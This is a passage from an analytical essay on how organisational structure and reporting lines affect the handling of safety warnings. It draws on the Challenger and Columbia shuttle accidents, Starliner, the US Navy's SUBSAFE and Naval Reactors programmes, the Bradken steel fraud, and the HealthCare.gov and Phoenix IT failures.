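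That restriction shows how long the warning had stayed at Marshall. Since 1982, NASA had listed the joint as an item with no back-up whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a flight returned with unexpectedly deep O-ring erosion in another booster joint, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a finding serious enough to justify not launching. He then waived it for six flights in a row. NASA's rules required project offices to report such constraints to Level II, but neither Aldrich nor Moore heard of this one.

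In principle, Aldrich could have found out in several other ways. Projects had to log every in-flight anomaly and submit it to his office, but the booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly. Headquarters and Marshall reviewed the seals together in the summer of 1985 without involving him, and the budget for new test casings also bypassed his office. The flight readiness reviews mentioned erosion only briefly, as something of no concern. Every channel that reached Aldrich therefore depended on the judgement of the booster project, which considered the erosion acceptable. The Commission complained of a tendency at Marshall to contain serious problems and resolve them internally.

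### The silent safety programme

In a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program", the Rogers Commission said it was surprised that, after many hours of testimony, no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference call, and there was none on the team that managed the countdown.

The reporting line was part of the explanation. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the shuttle hardware. Most of the safety offices at Kennedy reported to the supervisors responsible for getting shuttles ready to fly. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety overall and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

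But the safety staff also made mistakes that a different boss might not have prevented. Until 1983, projects had to report all flight-critical problems to Level II. NASA then dropped most of this requirement because the safety director at the Johnson Space Center asked to streamline the system. Marshall's quality office had records that would have revealed the danger, but nobody had assembled them. Only one O-ring in this type of joint was damaged over the first nine shuttle flights, but more than half of the flights from the tenth onwards had some damage. The office's director, Wiley Bunn, said that once assembled, the data "jumps off the page at you". His office also kept wrongly labelling the joint as having a back-up, and had not corrected the label five weeks after the accident.

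The Rogers Commission recommended a new safety office, independent of the programmes, whose head would report directly to NASA's Administrator. The office would have enough staff and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. The Commission also wanted to give the shuttle programme manager control of funding and work at the centres, so that Marshall could no longer bypass him. Bad news would then reach him more easily, but he would also be more powerful, so the safety office would need to be strong enough to oppose him.

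NASA created the new post and appointed George Rodney, from the aerospace company Martin Marietta. It went further than the Commission had asked on the shuttle safety panel. The Commission had proposed that the panel report to the programme manager, but NASA officials told GAO, the audit office of Congress, that it would be more independent if it reported to the new safety chief.

On the main point, NASA did less than the Commission had asked. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) explains that the new office never received direct authority over all of NASA's safety work. Each human spaceflight centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director. NASA therefore had a safety chief with access to the Administrator but without authority over most of the people who might notice a danger.

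### Three requests for a picture

About 81 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers reviewing the launch film noticed the strike the next day but could not see whether it had done any damage. A group of NASA and contractor engineers, the Debris Assessment Team, began to estimate the damage with a program called Crater. The foam was about 400 times larger than the debris engineers had used to validate the program. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the thickness of the heat-shield tiles, but the team discounted this because the program had overestimated damage in tests with small debris. The team needed to know where the foam had struck, and the US military could photograph the shuttle in orbit.

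Bob Page, of the film review group, made the first request for pictures to the shuttle manager Wayne Hale on 17 January. On 21 January, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance asked Lambert Austin, who headed shuttle systems integration, for pictures on behalf of employees on the Debris Assessment Team. The same day, the team asked its NASA co-chairman, Rodney Rocha, to request them too. He sent his request to Paul Shack, a manager in the engineering directorate at Johnson, rather than through the mission's chain of command, which was the usual route. The mission's managers had taken little part in the team's work.

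Austin and Hale each contacted the Defense Department, and the military began to prepare. On the morning of 22 January, Austin told Linda Ham about the request. Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which was in charge of the flight. She asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and none did, but she never asked the Debris Assessment Team. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it, which ended the first two attempts.

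Rocha's attempt ended when Shack e-mailed him that the office in charge of the orbiter was not requesting outside images. The team took this as a refusal of its own request. In fact, Ham had stopped the approaches by Hale and Austin, and she later said she had not known the team wanted pictures. The engineers therefore believed that managers had considered and rejected their reasons, but the manager who made the decision had apparently never heard them.

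Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. The next day, a member of the mission operations staff offered to pursue the request through her own channels. He declined because he expected that the same programme managers would have to approve it and thought they would refuse without definitive data. This sense of futility often keeps employees silent, and here it left a second route unused.

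### Proving the need for evidence

A contractor manager had told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked team members what the term meant, most of them shrugged. The team needed images to find out how bad the damage was, but had to show that it was bad before NASA would seek them. As in 1986, the engineers had to prove danger, although this time they were asking only for information.

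A simple calculation shows how demanding this test was. Suppose again that a delayed launch is a loss of 1 and a disaster is a loss of 20. Taking the pictures would have interrupted some experiments, a loss of perhaps 0.02. Suppose also that if the pictures had revealed fatal damage, there was a one-in-four chance of saving the crew. The pictures would then have been worth taking if the chance of fatal damage exceeded 0.02 / (0.25 × 20) = 0.4%, a risk too small for the team to have ruled out.

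Ham, however, thought there was almost no chance of saving the crew. She told the Mission Management Team on 21 January that nobody could do much about damage during the flight. If she was right, the pictures could not have helped this crew. But nobody had investigated whether the crew could be saved, and the Board later concluded that NASA might have been able to rescue them with the shuttle Atlantis, which was already being prepared.

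Ham was also due to help manage the next launch, about a month later, and NASA's rules would have delayed it if the foam had counted as a serious unresolved problem. When she reread NASA's justification for flying after an earlier loss of foam, she wrote to her boss that it "was lousy then and still is". The Board took this as evidence that her attention had already shifted from the danger Columbia faced to the consequences for later launches.

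The senior managers understood the danger. On 22 January, Ham asked by e-mail whether they could say that lost foam could never cause dangerous damage. Austin replied "NO" and explained how an impact could lead to structural failure during re-entry. According to the Board, the key managers were asking the right question and admitted the danger, but little action followed. This is close to a textbook case of the deaf effect.

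The team presented its analysis on 24 January to a room so full that people stood in the corridor. It had found no threat to the flight, but stressed how uncertain this was. An hour later, a manager summarised the work to the Mission Management Team without the engineers' charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but Ham summed up by saying the damage would only mean repairs after landing. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes did not mention the foam. Two days later, Rocha himself wrote that the last of the analyses showed no safety issue. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and its seven astronauts died.

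### Safety staff who depended on the programme

NASA's safety organisation also had a chance to get the pictures. On 22 January, a safety manager at headquarters called both the shuttle safety office at Johnson and Bryan O'Connor, the agency's head of safety, about possibly asking the military for them. The official at Johnson had heard that the foam strike was "in-family", NASA's term for an event within past experience. O'Connor said he would defer to the shuttle's managers.

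O'Connor was an associate administrator in charge of safety, the kind of official the Rogers Commission had asked for, and he did not report to any shuttle manager. His direct line to the Administrator was not enough to make him intervene.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* places the explanation mainly at levels below O'Connor. NASA had told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the Board found that this did not reflect reality. It also found that shuttle safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis. The safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for its resources and could not carry out detailed analyses of its own. O'Connor could have objected, but he would have had little independent analysis with which to challenge the programme's assurances.

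### Technical authority and formal dissent

The Board wanted to take two powers away from the programme. According to *Organizational Structure*, part of a NASA review of how the Board's findings applied across the agency, an independent technical authority would have complete control over technical requirements and waivers, and an independent safety organisation would have line authority over safety staff at every level. The Board had studied the US Navy's submarine and reactor programmes, which keep similar powers separate. Board member Stephen Turcotte told reporters that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", Warwick reported.

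Mulloy was responsible for the boosters' schedule and could also waive the O-ring constraint that would otherwise have delayed it. Had the Board's proposed technical authority existed then, an engineer with no responsibility for schedule or cost would have had to agree to each of the six waivers. The Board also wanted this authority to be funded directly by headquarters and to decide what counted as an anomaly, the classification that had kept erosion out of Aldrich's reports.

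NASA set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 to do independent tests and analyses on difficult problems. Employees anywhere in the agency can bring it a concern. This addresses O'Connor's difficulty in particular, because a safety chief who doubts a programme's figures can ask the center for independent ones.

NASA eventually settled on a system of technical authority in which engineers, safety staff and medical staff each have their own line of authority, funded separately from the programme. The programme manager still decides whether to accept a risk, but if the risk affects safety, the technical authorities must agree and the people exposed to it must consent. This gives the programme manager less freedom than Mulloy had, but the lines of authority run through NASA's centres, whose directors also want to win and keep programmes.

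Under the formal dissent procedure, an individual who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or dissent formally. She can dissent formally if she thinks the matter is important enough for a higher level to review and asks for it to be put on record. She and the person she disagrees with then write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and their recommendations. They take this to the next level of management in both the programme and the technical line, which must answer. If she still disagrees, she can appeal upwards, in the end to the Administrator.

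This procedure would have suited Rocha, who could have sent his e-mail over Shack's head without breaking any rule. It would have helped Boisjoly less. When the conference call resumed, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly did disagree, but he believed that managers were entitled to hear an engineer's advice and then decide for themselves. He also worked for a contractor, and the launch was less than eleven hours away. A procedure that the dissenter has to start won't help if she thinks the decision rightly belongs to someone else.

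### Starliner

The crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2024 tested these arrangements. In June, the capsule carried astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station for a planned stay of about a week. Helium leaked from the propulsion system, and several thrusters failed as Starliner approached the station. Boeing argued over the summer that the capsule could safely bring the crew home. NASA's engineers could not adequately explain why the thrusters had failed, and in August the agency decided to bring the capsule back empty. It landed safely in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

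In this decision, NASA required proof that the vehicle was safe, as Boisjoly had expected it to in 1986. The contractor said Starliner was safe, but the engineers had doubts they could not resolve, and NASA decided against bringing the crew home in it because of those doubts. Starliner's safe landing does not show that NASA was too cautious. But the decision was unusually easy to make because another company's capsule could bring the crew home. Thiokol's managers had no such alternative to offer their customer. NASA had also launched the crew even though thrusters had failed on Starliner's uncrewed test flight in 2022.

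After the flight, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that Congress established after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, criticised NASA for not promptly declaring a mishap. A declaration starts a formal investigation under set rules. Without one, the people who ran the programme keep more control over how to classify and investigate the event. NASA later carried out its own investigation, and in February 2026, about twenty months after the flight, it classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, was more troubled by failures of leadership and decision-making than by the hardware.

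In all three cases, how NASA classified the problem made a difference. Marshall did not call erosion an anomaly, shuttle managers treated the foam as in-family, and NASA did not at first call Starliner's flight a mishap. By 2024, people outside the programme could block a dangerous return, but that did not ensure that NASA promptly classified the flight correctly.

### Vaughan's objection

Diane Vaughan, whose idea of the normalisation of deviance comes from this case, doubted that the launch chain was the main problem. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that the people at Marshall and Thiokol had followed their own rules and had not knowingly gambled with safety. Each time they found a damaged O-ring, they examined it and recorded a technical reason for accepting the damage. Each decision then became the baseline for the next. By January 1986, they shared a view of what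 was normal and what counted as a proper engineering argument, and a warning based on the colour of grease did not meet that standard. On this view, competent people heard the warning but did not change their judgement of the risk, and they might have done the same under different reporting lines.

The testimony gives her considerable support. The Rogers Commission itself described how managers first failed to recognise the joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Boisjoly had accepted flights at ordinary temperatures, and the main chart he showed that night also gave the reasons for continuing to fly. During Thiokol's break, Hardy discussed the data with his advisers at Marshall, and none disagreed with him.

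A run of successful flights also makes this kind of mistake easy, because anyone who took part in them would see them as stronger evidence of safety than they are. If one launch in twenty would end in disaster, there would still be a 29% chance of 24 safe launches in a row (0.95<sup>24</sup>), so Mulloy's 24 flights were weak evidence that the seals were safe.

At the review before the previous flight, officials had classed the loss of foam as an accepted risk. Anyone who called it a danger to Columbia would have contradicted a consensus that many of them had helped to form a few months earlier. According to an e-mail from Shack, O'Connor had attended to the problem himself and had asked for an assessment of the hazard. He worked outside the programme but still deferred to it in January.

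Vaughan contributed to the Board's work, and in line with her account, the Board wrote that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. But it also held that the organisation's structure sustained these habits. NASA had appointed new directors at all three shuttle centres after Challenger, yet seventeen years later the schedule pressure, the silence of safety staff and the tolerance of unexpected damage had returned. New people had picked up the same habits, perhaps because the money, the deadlines and the safety staff's dependence on the programme still encouraged them.

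After Challenger, the centres kept control of their own safety staff, so NASA never carried out the part of the reform that mattered most here. Columbia is therefore poor evidence that an independent safety line fails, though someone on Vaughan's side could reply that NASA's reorganisation after Challenger did not get rid of the habits either. O'Connor's decision to defer is some evidence that independence at the top is not enough.

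The habits were also less widely shared than the objection suggests. Thiokol's engineers wanted to wait for warmer weather, Reinartz's deputy wanted to tell Aldrich, and every member of the Debris Assessment Team supported asking for pictures. In both cases, people who had not come to see the danger as normal, or at least not enough to ignore it, spoke up. Under the organisation chart, others could overrule them without having to explain themselves to anyone outside the project. A different chart could not have guaranteed that an outsider would see things differently, because for that she would also need her own data and the means to test it, which O'Connor lacked.

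## The US Navy: submarine safety and the naval reactor programme

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave three examples of organisations that handled dangerous technology better than NASA, and two of them came from the US Navy. One of these, the submarine safety programme, began after the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, about 200 miles off the north-eastern coast of the United States, killing all 129 people on board.

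Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last stay in a shipyard, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them and found that 14% were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 would have been substandard. The yard ran the tests on condition that they did not delay the ship, and she went to sea with most of her joints not ultrasonically tested.

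Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best guess at what followed. At least one joint failed and the engine room flooded. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the pipes carrying the air meant to blow water out of the ballast tanks.

### Three offices and one certificate

The Navy created the SUBSAFE programme less than two months later. It is meant to keep the sea out of a submarine and to let the crew recover if water gets in. A submarine needs SUBSAFE certification before its sea trials and again before unrestricted operations, and the Navy must maintain the certification throughout the submarine's service.

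Three offices share responsibility for submarine safety. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule and must comply with the safety requirements. The technical authority, a separate engineering office, controls those requirements. The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office, which the Navy added in 1985, audits everyone who does SUBSAFE work, including contractors and headquarters.

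A programme manager who wants to depart from a requirement must make a formal request to the technical authority. The safety office must also agree, according to NASA (2002), the first report from an exchange in which NASA and the Navy studied each other's safety practices. The engineers who approve such departures hold personal warrants for their subjects and are accountable for their decisions. The Navy lets some shipyards and field offices accept defects themselves, but only within written limits.

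Certification requires what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as weld records, test results and forms on which workers sign for what they did. An independent reviewer checks these records, and the Navy keeps them for the life of the submarine. Sullivan said there can be no certificate without them, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Under SUBSAFE, a missing test record for a joint is enough to hold up a submarine, even if nobody can say what is wrong with the joint, whereas engineers on the night before Challenger's launch had to prove that a joint would fail.

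At the end, the programme manager presents the evidence to a certifying official, with representatives of the technical authority and the safety office in the room. Both must agree, and any participant can stop the process until the issue is resolved. The official must also review any dissenting opinions. These rules prevent a manager from summarising the engineers' doubts in their absence, as happened with the analysis of Columbia's foam strike.

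Giving several people a veto usually causes more false alarms. The Navy limits these by writing requirements that shipyards can meet. Disputes will then often be about whether a record exists, which is easier to settle than whether a risk is acceptable. The Navy also grants few waivers. The shuttle programme, by contrast, listed 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the orbiter and kill its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them.

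The programme and safety offices are less separate for overhauled submarines than for new ones. For a new submarine, the programme manager reports through a chain of command to an assistant secretary of the Navy, and the safety office reports through another to the Chief of Naval Operations. For a submarine coming out of a major overhaul, both answer to the same deputy commander, who also signs the certificate. NASA's team wrote that the safety office is still independent under this arrangement. That may well be true, since the final say on technical requirements lies elsewhere, but it would be risky for the office to depend on a deputy commander with a backlog of overhauls.

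### Sixteen losses, then one

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. When Sullivan testified in October 2003, it had lost only one since SUBSAFE began, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men on board.

The Navy counts Scorpion separately because she did not have SUBSAFE certification. Sullivan added that, on the evidence, she sank for reasons the programme would not have addressed. Suspicion is reasonable when an organisation leaves a disaster out of its safety record, and Sullivan's reason depends on the Navy's own reading of the evidence. But even with Scorpion included, the Navy lost one submarine in those forty years, compared with about thirteen at the old rate.

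The old rate is a poor guide to what would have happened without SUBSAFE, because it covers nearly half a century in which submarines changed enormously. The drop is much too large to be luck, but some of it probably came from improvements to submarines that would have happened anyway.

### One admiral, two departments

Naval Reactors, the Navy's other model programme, is responsible for the nuclear plants that power its submarines and aircraft carriers. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded it in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan set out its structure in an executive order, which Congress later wrote into law. The director is a four-star admiral with an eight-year term, the longest fixed term in the US military. The director also holds a senior post in the Department of Energy, because Rickover needed authority over both the ships and the government's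 nuclear research.

In *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*, Bowman, who had then been director for more than seven years, said that the position needs continuity and stature. The long term protects a director from a superior who wants to replace him for holding up a ship. It also makes it harder for him to leave trouble to his successor, because a director who expects to serve eight years will bear more of the loss from his own mistakes than the manager in the earlier example, who could leave half of it to others.

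The director's double appointment makes pressure from one department less effective. If the Navy wants a reactor at sea sooner than the director thinks is safe, he still has a position and a superior outside the Navy. The double appointment also stops the two departments from blaming each other, since the same person is responsible for the reactor's design and its operation.

About 50 people report directly to the director, an admiral, few enough for him to hear them all properly. They include his representatives at shipyards, laboratories and major suppliers. A shipyard representative sees the work every day but belongs to headquarters. According to the second report of the exchange (NASA, 2003), the heads of these field offices write to the director every two weeks and speak to him privately at least as often. They come from headquarters, and many return to its highest posts. A shipyard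 manager who dislikes a finding therefore has no control over the letter or the writer's career.

The main contractors receive a fixed fee on top of their costs and no bonuses, so a laboratory does not lose a bonus by asking for more time. During tests of a new reactor plant, representatives of the shipyard, the crew, the design laboratory and the local Naval Reactors office must decide unanimously, and those who monitor the plant can stop an operation they think unsafe.

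Bowman also told Congress that his staff brought him both sides of a disagreement and that nobody ever feared reprisal. As director, he was badly placed to know whether anyone feared reprisal, because employees who were afraid of him would be unlikely to say so.

Another weakness is that all 50 routes lead to the director, who is responsible for budgets and procurement as well as safety. The only outside safety reviews of the plants are by the civilian nuclear regulator and its advisory committee, which examine new designs. The director's long term and double appointment protect him from his superiors, but they do little to protect an engineer who thinks the director is wrong.

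### Why the Board chose the Navy, and NASA's reservations

The Columbia Board's main reason was that both programmes kept technical authority and funding for safety matters away from programme managers. It recommended the same separation to NASA so that the engineers responsible for the requirements would have as much say as the managers.

Training was another reason. Since 1996, Naval Reactors had taught the lessons of the Challenger accident to more than 5,000 people, while NASA had not regularly used any of its own accidents to train new engineers.

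The Board's third example was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks for the US Air Force whether rockets are ready to launch. The rockets it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. This is the only one of the three examples with a comparison group, although the two sets of rockets may have differed in other ways.

According to SpaceNews, Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the Board, told Congress he wanted a permanent structure because cost and schedule pressure would return within 18 months. He thought NASA should not then have to rely on top managers stepping in.

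NASA had become interested in the Navy before the Columbia accident. The agency's first report on their exchange, published four weeks before the shuttle's launch, suggested that NASA consider the Navy's model for independent checks. Forty Navy staff were at the Kennedy Space Center for briefings on shuttle safety in the week of the launch.

The second report, from July 2003, gave several reasons for caution about the comparison. Naval reactors have large safety margins and tend to fail slowly, whereas a fault on the shuttle can destroy it before anyone has time to respond. This difference weakens the comparison with Naval Reactors more than the one with SUBSAFE, because NASA classed submarines with the shuttle as systems that can fail quickly.

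Experience was a more serious difference. Naval Reactors had built 27 plant designs and run them for more than 5,400 reactor-years, while the shuttles had spent about three years in orbit. The Navy could therefore write strict requirements that it knew people could meet. NASA described its own requirements as closer to goals, many of which it knew it would not achieve. If NASA had been as reluctant as the Navy to grant waivers, the shuttle might never have flown.

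The Board acknowledged that the organisations differed in size, complexity and mission but thought the lessons still applied. I think they do apply to who should decide, since even a decision based on weak evidence is better made by someone without a launch date to meet. I am less convinced that they apply to how well that person would decide, because a Navy engineer can often compare a part with a proven standard, while an equally independent engineer at NASA would more often have to guess.

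### The Bradken foundry

Evidence-based certification fails if the evidence is false. A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, which Bradken bought in 2008, made steel castings for submarine hulls. Its director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified the results of strength and toughness tests from 1985 to 2017, according to Fox News' *Metallurgist Elaine Thomas pleads guilty to fraud after falsifying steel-test results*. In particular, the steel had failed a test of whether it would crack in extreme cold, according to The Maritime Executive's *Metallurgist Sentenced to 2.5 Years for Faking Submarine Steel Tests*.

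The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports that Thomas falsified results for more than 240 productions of steel, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy, and that the fraud affected 30 submarines. The Navy spent nearly $14 million, including 50,000 hours of engineering work, assessing the parts and the risk. The judge called the fraud "a crime of pride and ego" and said that Thomas thought she knew better than the people who set the standards. If the judge was right, changing her pay or whom she reported to might not have stopped her.

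The fraud began the year the Navy set up its independent safety office and continued for 32 years. Auditors who check only that a test record exists and has the right signature will pass a good forgery, so they needed test results that did not come from Thomas. About half of the productions had false results, so a random sample of five would have had about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>) of including at least one of them. A few independent tests could therefore have exposed the fraud decades earlier, provided they reproduced the original failures.

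In May 2017, a laboratory employee noticed that someone had altered test cards, and this internal warning exposed the fraud. There is no evidence that Bradken's management knew about it before then. The company told the Navy about the discrepancies but then suggested that they did not result from fraud. The Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020) says that these misleading statements hindered the Navy's investigation and its efforts to deal with the risk. Like the engineers at Thiokol, the employee worked for a supplier, and the warning reached the government through managers who had an interest in keeping it as a customer. Bradken later created an audit and risk committee and new posts to oversee its laboratory.

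Outside the Navy, the Department of Energy's *Falsified Test Results for Components that have Potential Safety Implications* (April 2022) instructed the department's sites to find and evaluate any parts they might have bought from Bradken.

No submarine is reported to have sunk because of the steel, which is reassuring about the Navy's safety margins. But an important check failed for 32 years without any reported loss as a result, so the loss record cannot show that the other checks were working.

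### How much credit the structure deserves

SUBSAFE also has an easier task than many safety programmes. It deals with flooding and recovery, and leaves fires, weapons and reactors to others. The danger from seawater under pressure is the same as it was in 1963, so a rule learned from one submarine usually applies to the next. AI developers have no comparable set of proven standards.

The Navy's approach is also expensive. In 2003, Naval Reactors had about 620 people at headquarters and in field offices, and its two laboratories employed about 5,500 more. That is roughly 60 people for each of its 103 reactors, not counting crews and shipyard workers. The Columbia Board thought SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressure, because a submarine cannot go to sea without its certificate. But Sullivan told Congress that mandatory staff cuts made him worry about whether his engineers could keep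 up proper support and oversight.

The effect of reporting lines is hard to isolate because so much money, training and selection is also involved. The director of Naval Reactors interviews every officer who applies to the programme, and SUBSAFE staff listen each year to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. The two programmes also have different structures. SUBSAFE gives safety audits to a separate office, while Bowman said that safety at Naval Reactors was everyone's job and should not belong to a separate department. Rickover warned Congress in 1979 against picking out one feature as the key to his programme's success, and Bowman agreed.

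The best evidence that structure matters comes from the mid-1980s, when SUBSAFE was in trouble. In 1984, the Navy ordered a thorough evaluation of the programme, and in September 1985 it created the independent safety office. The new office's audits found discrepancies, and several SUBSAFE components failed or had other problems. A group of senior experts then reviewed the programme, which the Challenger accident had made more urgent. They found complacency after years of success, and that some people had begun to treat requirements as goals.

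This was the normalisation of deviance, in a programme with strict rules and a disaster in living memory. The Navy caught it before losing a certified submarine, whereas NASA discovered its own version after losing a shuttle. The new office probably helped, because its auditors were not responsible for delivering submarines. But the Navy's leaders had ordered the evaluation a year before the office existed, so they deserve at least some of the credit for looking for problems without a new reporting line.

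## Three public IT and benefit programmes: HealthCare.gov, Phoenix and Robodebt

Websites, payrolls and benefit systems usually have weaker checks than NASA and the Navy, where a wrong decision can destroy a vehicle within minutes and some engineers' main job is to prevent that. Official inquiries have examined three failures of such systems in detail: HealthCare.gov, an American website for buying health insurance; Phoenix, a Canadian payroll system; and Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering benefit overpayments. In all three, somebody had described the main problem in writing before the programme started.

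### HealthCare.gov: 18 warnings and no single leader

The US Affordable Care Act of 2010 required the federal government to run an insurance marketplace for people in states that did not build their own. A small new office ran the project at first, and its director reported directly to the Secretary of Health and Human Services. In January 2011, the department moved the project to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a large agency with the money and staff that the office lacked. One CMS division wrote the policy, another built the website, and others managed the contracts and the budget. No official below the CMS Administrator was responsible for the whole project.

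The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the department's internal watchdog, interviewed 86 people about what followed. When investigators asked who had led the project, staff named four different divisions, and several people pointed to posts that nobody had filled.

The inspector general counted 18 documented warnings between July 2011 and July 2013, all of which detailed the project's shortcomings and went formally to senior leaders or project managers at CMS. A technical adviser sent six reports to the Administrator and the leaders of the policy division in 2012. TurningPoint Global Solutions wrote 11 scathing technical reports over 2012 and 2013. In early 2013, the Secretary hired McKinsey consultants to review how CMS was managing the project.

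TurningPoint presented its reports only to technical staff, who could judge the code, while McKinsey presented its recommendations only to senior officials, who could reorganise the project. The deputy chief information officer, who led the technical work, did not know what McKinsey had found. This division explains only part of the failure, because the Administrator had received both McKinsey's recommendations and the adviser's six reports.

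CMS did act on one piece of advice, though weakly. In late 2011, the White House's chief information officer recommended that the project have a chief executive, and later reviewers repeated this. CMS gave the job to its chief operating officer in early 2013, but did not define the responsibilities or announce the appointment, which staff later said "the group sort of knew" about. The new leader also still had to run the agency's operations without a deputy.

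By the summer, technical staff had begun to tell their leaders less. CMS had wanted to launch a fairly simple early component for creating accounts by the start of July. A week after that date, CMS's technical office found 105 defects in the component. Even then, many of those responsible did not want to raise the alarm, mostly because they believed they would succeed in the end. They were also too busy to brief executives and answer their questions, and bad reports had become so common that they no longer alarmed anyone. Staff kept quiet more from optimism and overwork than from the sense of futility that often silences employees, so a hotline or protection from dismissal would probably have helped little.

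CMS's leaders never formally discussed delaying the launch, which they had set for 1 October 2013. Some staff and contractors wrongly thought the law fixed this date, when it only required insurance coverage to begin by 1 January. The main contractor, CGI Federal, did not ask for more time because it expected CMS to refuse, given the White House's public commitment to the date. Others may have assumed somebody would postpone the launch at the last minute if the site did not work.

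One late objection did get a formal answer. Before a federal computer system can operate, a senior official must sign an authorisation that accepts the risk. On 24 September, CMS's chief information security officer warned that the main part of the marketplace needed more security testing. The chief information officer normally signed these authorisations, but he and his colleagues decided that someone more senior should sign this one. On 27 September, the Administrator signed a six-month authorisation on condition that CMS completed the tests. CMS did more of this testing in December.

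This procedure came close to a duty to answer, since it recorded the objection and the name of the person who accepted the risk. But it did not delay the launch, and the conditions concerned only security. CMS was also supposed to declare in the authorisation that the system's functions were good enough, but it had never fully tested whether the system's parts worked together.

On the first day, only six people managed to apply and choose an insurance plan. The site had five times as many simultaneous users as CMS had expected, but faults in the software would have caused serious trouble anyway. By early 2014, the estimated value of six key contracts had risen from $464 million to $824 million. Some of the increase paid for work that CMS added later, so it overstates the cost of ignoring the warnings. But CMS also had to pay for the hours CGI Federal spent correcting defects, because the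 contract made the government bear the risk of rising costs.

### What changed during the repair

On 22 October, the department announced new leadership. A project lead with business experience took over daily operations and reported to White House staff. Engineers from technology companies joined CMS staff and contractors, and managers assigned work by skill regardless of employer. CMS also hired a contractor, QSSI, to coordinate the technical work, which CMS's technical leaders had believed the agency was already doing. The site was working 42% of the time in early November and more than 90% by the end of the month. By the end of the first enrolment period, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan.

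The project received outside experts and the agency's full attention at the same time as the new chain of command, so the new chain of command can't be given all the credit. The visible failure had also ended any argument about whether there was a problem. The new arrangement involved so many managers and advisers that the inspector general thought it could easily have caused confusion, although everyone interviewed said that they had worked well together. Senior officials still promised the public a working site by the end of November without consulting the CMS leaders at the command centre.

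The preparations for the following year are better evidence of a lasting change. In April 2014, CMS cut about half of the new functions its managers had requested. It also set a deadline for code changes more than five weeks before enrolment opened, to leave time for testing. At the command centre, one person managed incidents and another reported problems to an executive on call, so engineers now knew who had to be told when something went wrong.

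It is unclear whether 18 warnings before a launch was unusual for CMS, because the inspector general did not count the warnings that came before its successful launches. CMS had also run into trouble in the previous decade with its website for Medicare's drug benefit, which opened three weeks late, and had recovered. One official recalled a feeling that "it is always like this on major projects". The failure of the simple account component was stronger evidence than the number of warnings, because it showed what the contractor could deliver.

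### Phoenix: three executives and eleven committees

The head of CMS received several of the warnings about HealthCare.gov, but the top official in the Canadian department responsible for Phoenix received none of the important warnings about that system.

In 2009, the Canadian government began replacing a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. The new software, Phoenix, and a central pay office in Miramichi, New Brunswick, were meant to save C$70 million a year. Three executives at Public Services and Procurement Canada ran the project. The department's most senior civil servant, the deputy minister, had to make sure somebody oversaw them, and three people held that post during the project's seven years.

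The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) traces many of the later problems to the decision to keep Phoenix within its approved budget. In spring 2012, IBM estimated that building and introducing the system would cost C$274 million. The Treasury Board, which approves such spending, had allowed C$155 million, and the department did not consider asking for more. Instead, the executives removed or deferred more than 100 functions, including processing requests for back pay. They also dropped some tests, assigned fewer staff and cut the interval between the two stages of the launch from seven months to two.

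The department had identified 984 functions that Phoenix needed at launch. Auditors examined 111 of them and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, about 16 had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them. So about 41% of the functions in the sample were missing or had failed testing. The department also never tested the system as a whole.

The plan for Phoenix included a pilot with one department, which would have shown how the system coped with real conditions while the old system continued to pay people. In June 2015, the executives cancelled the pilot because Phoenix had major defects and rescheduling would have delayed the launch. They kept the launch date, although defects serious enough to stop a trial in one department meant that Phoenix was hardly ready for use in 101.

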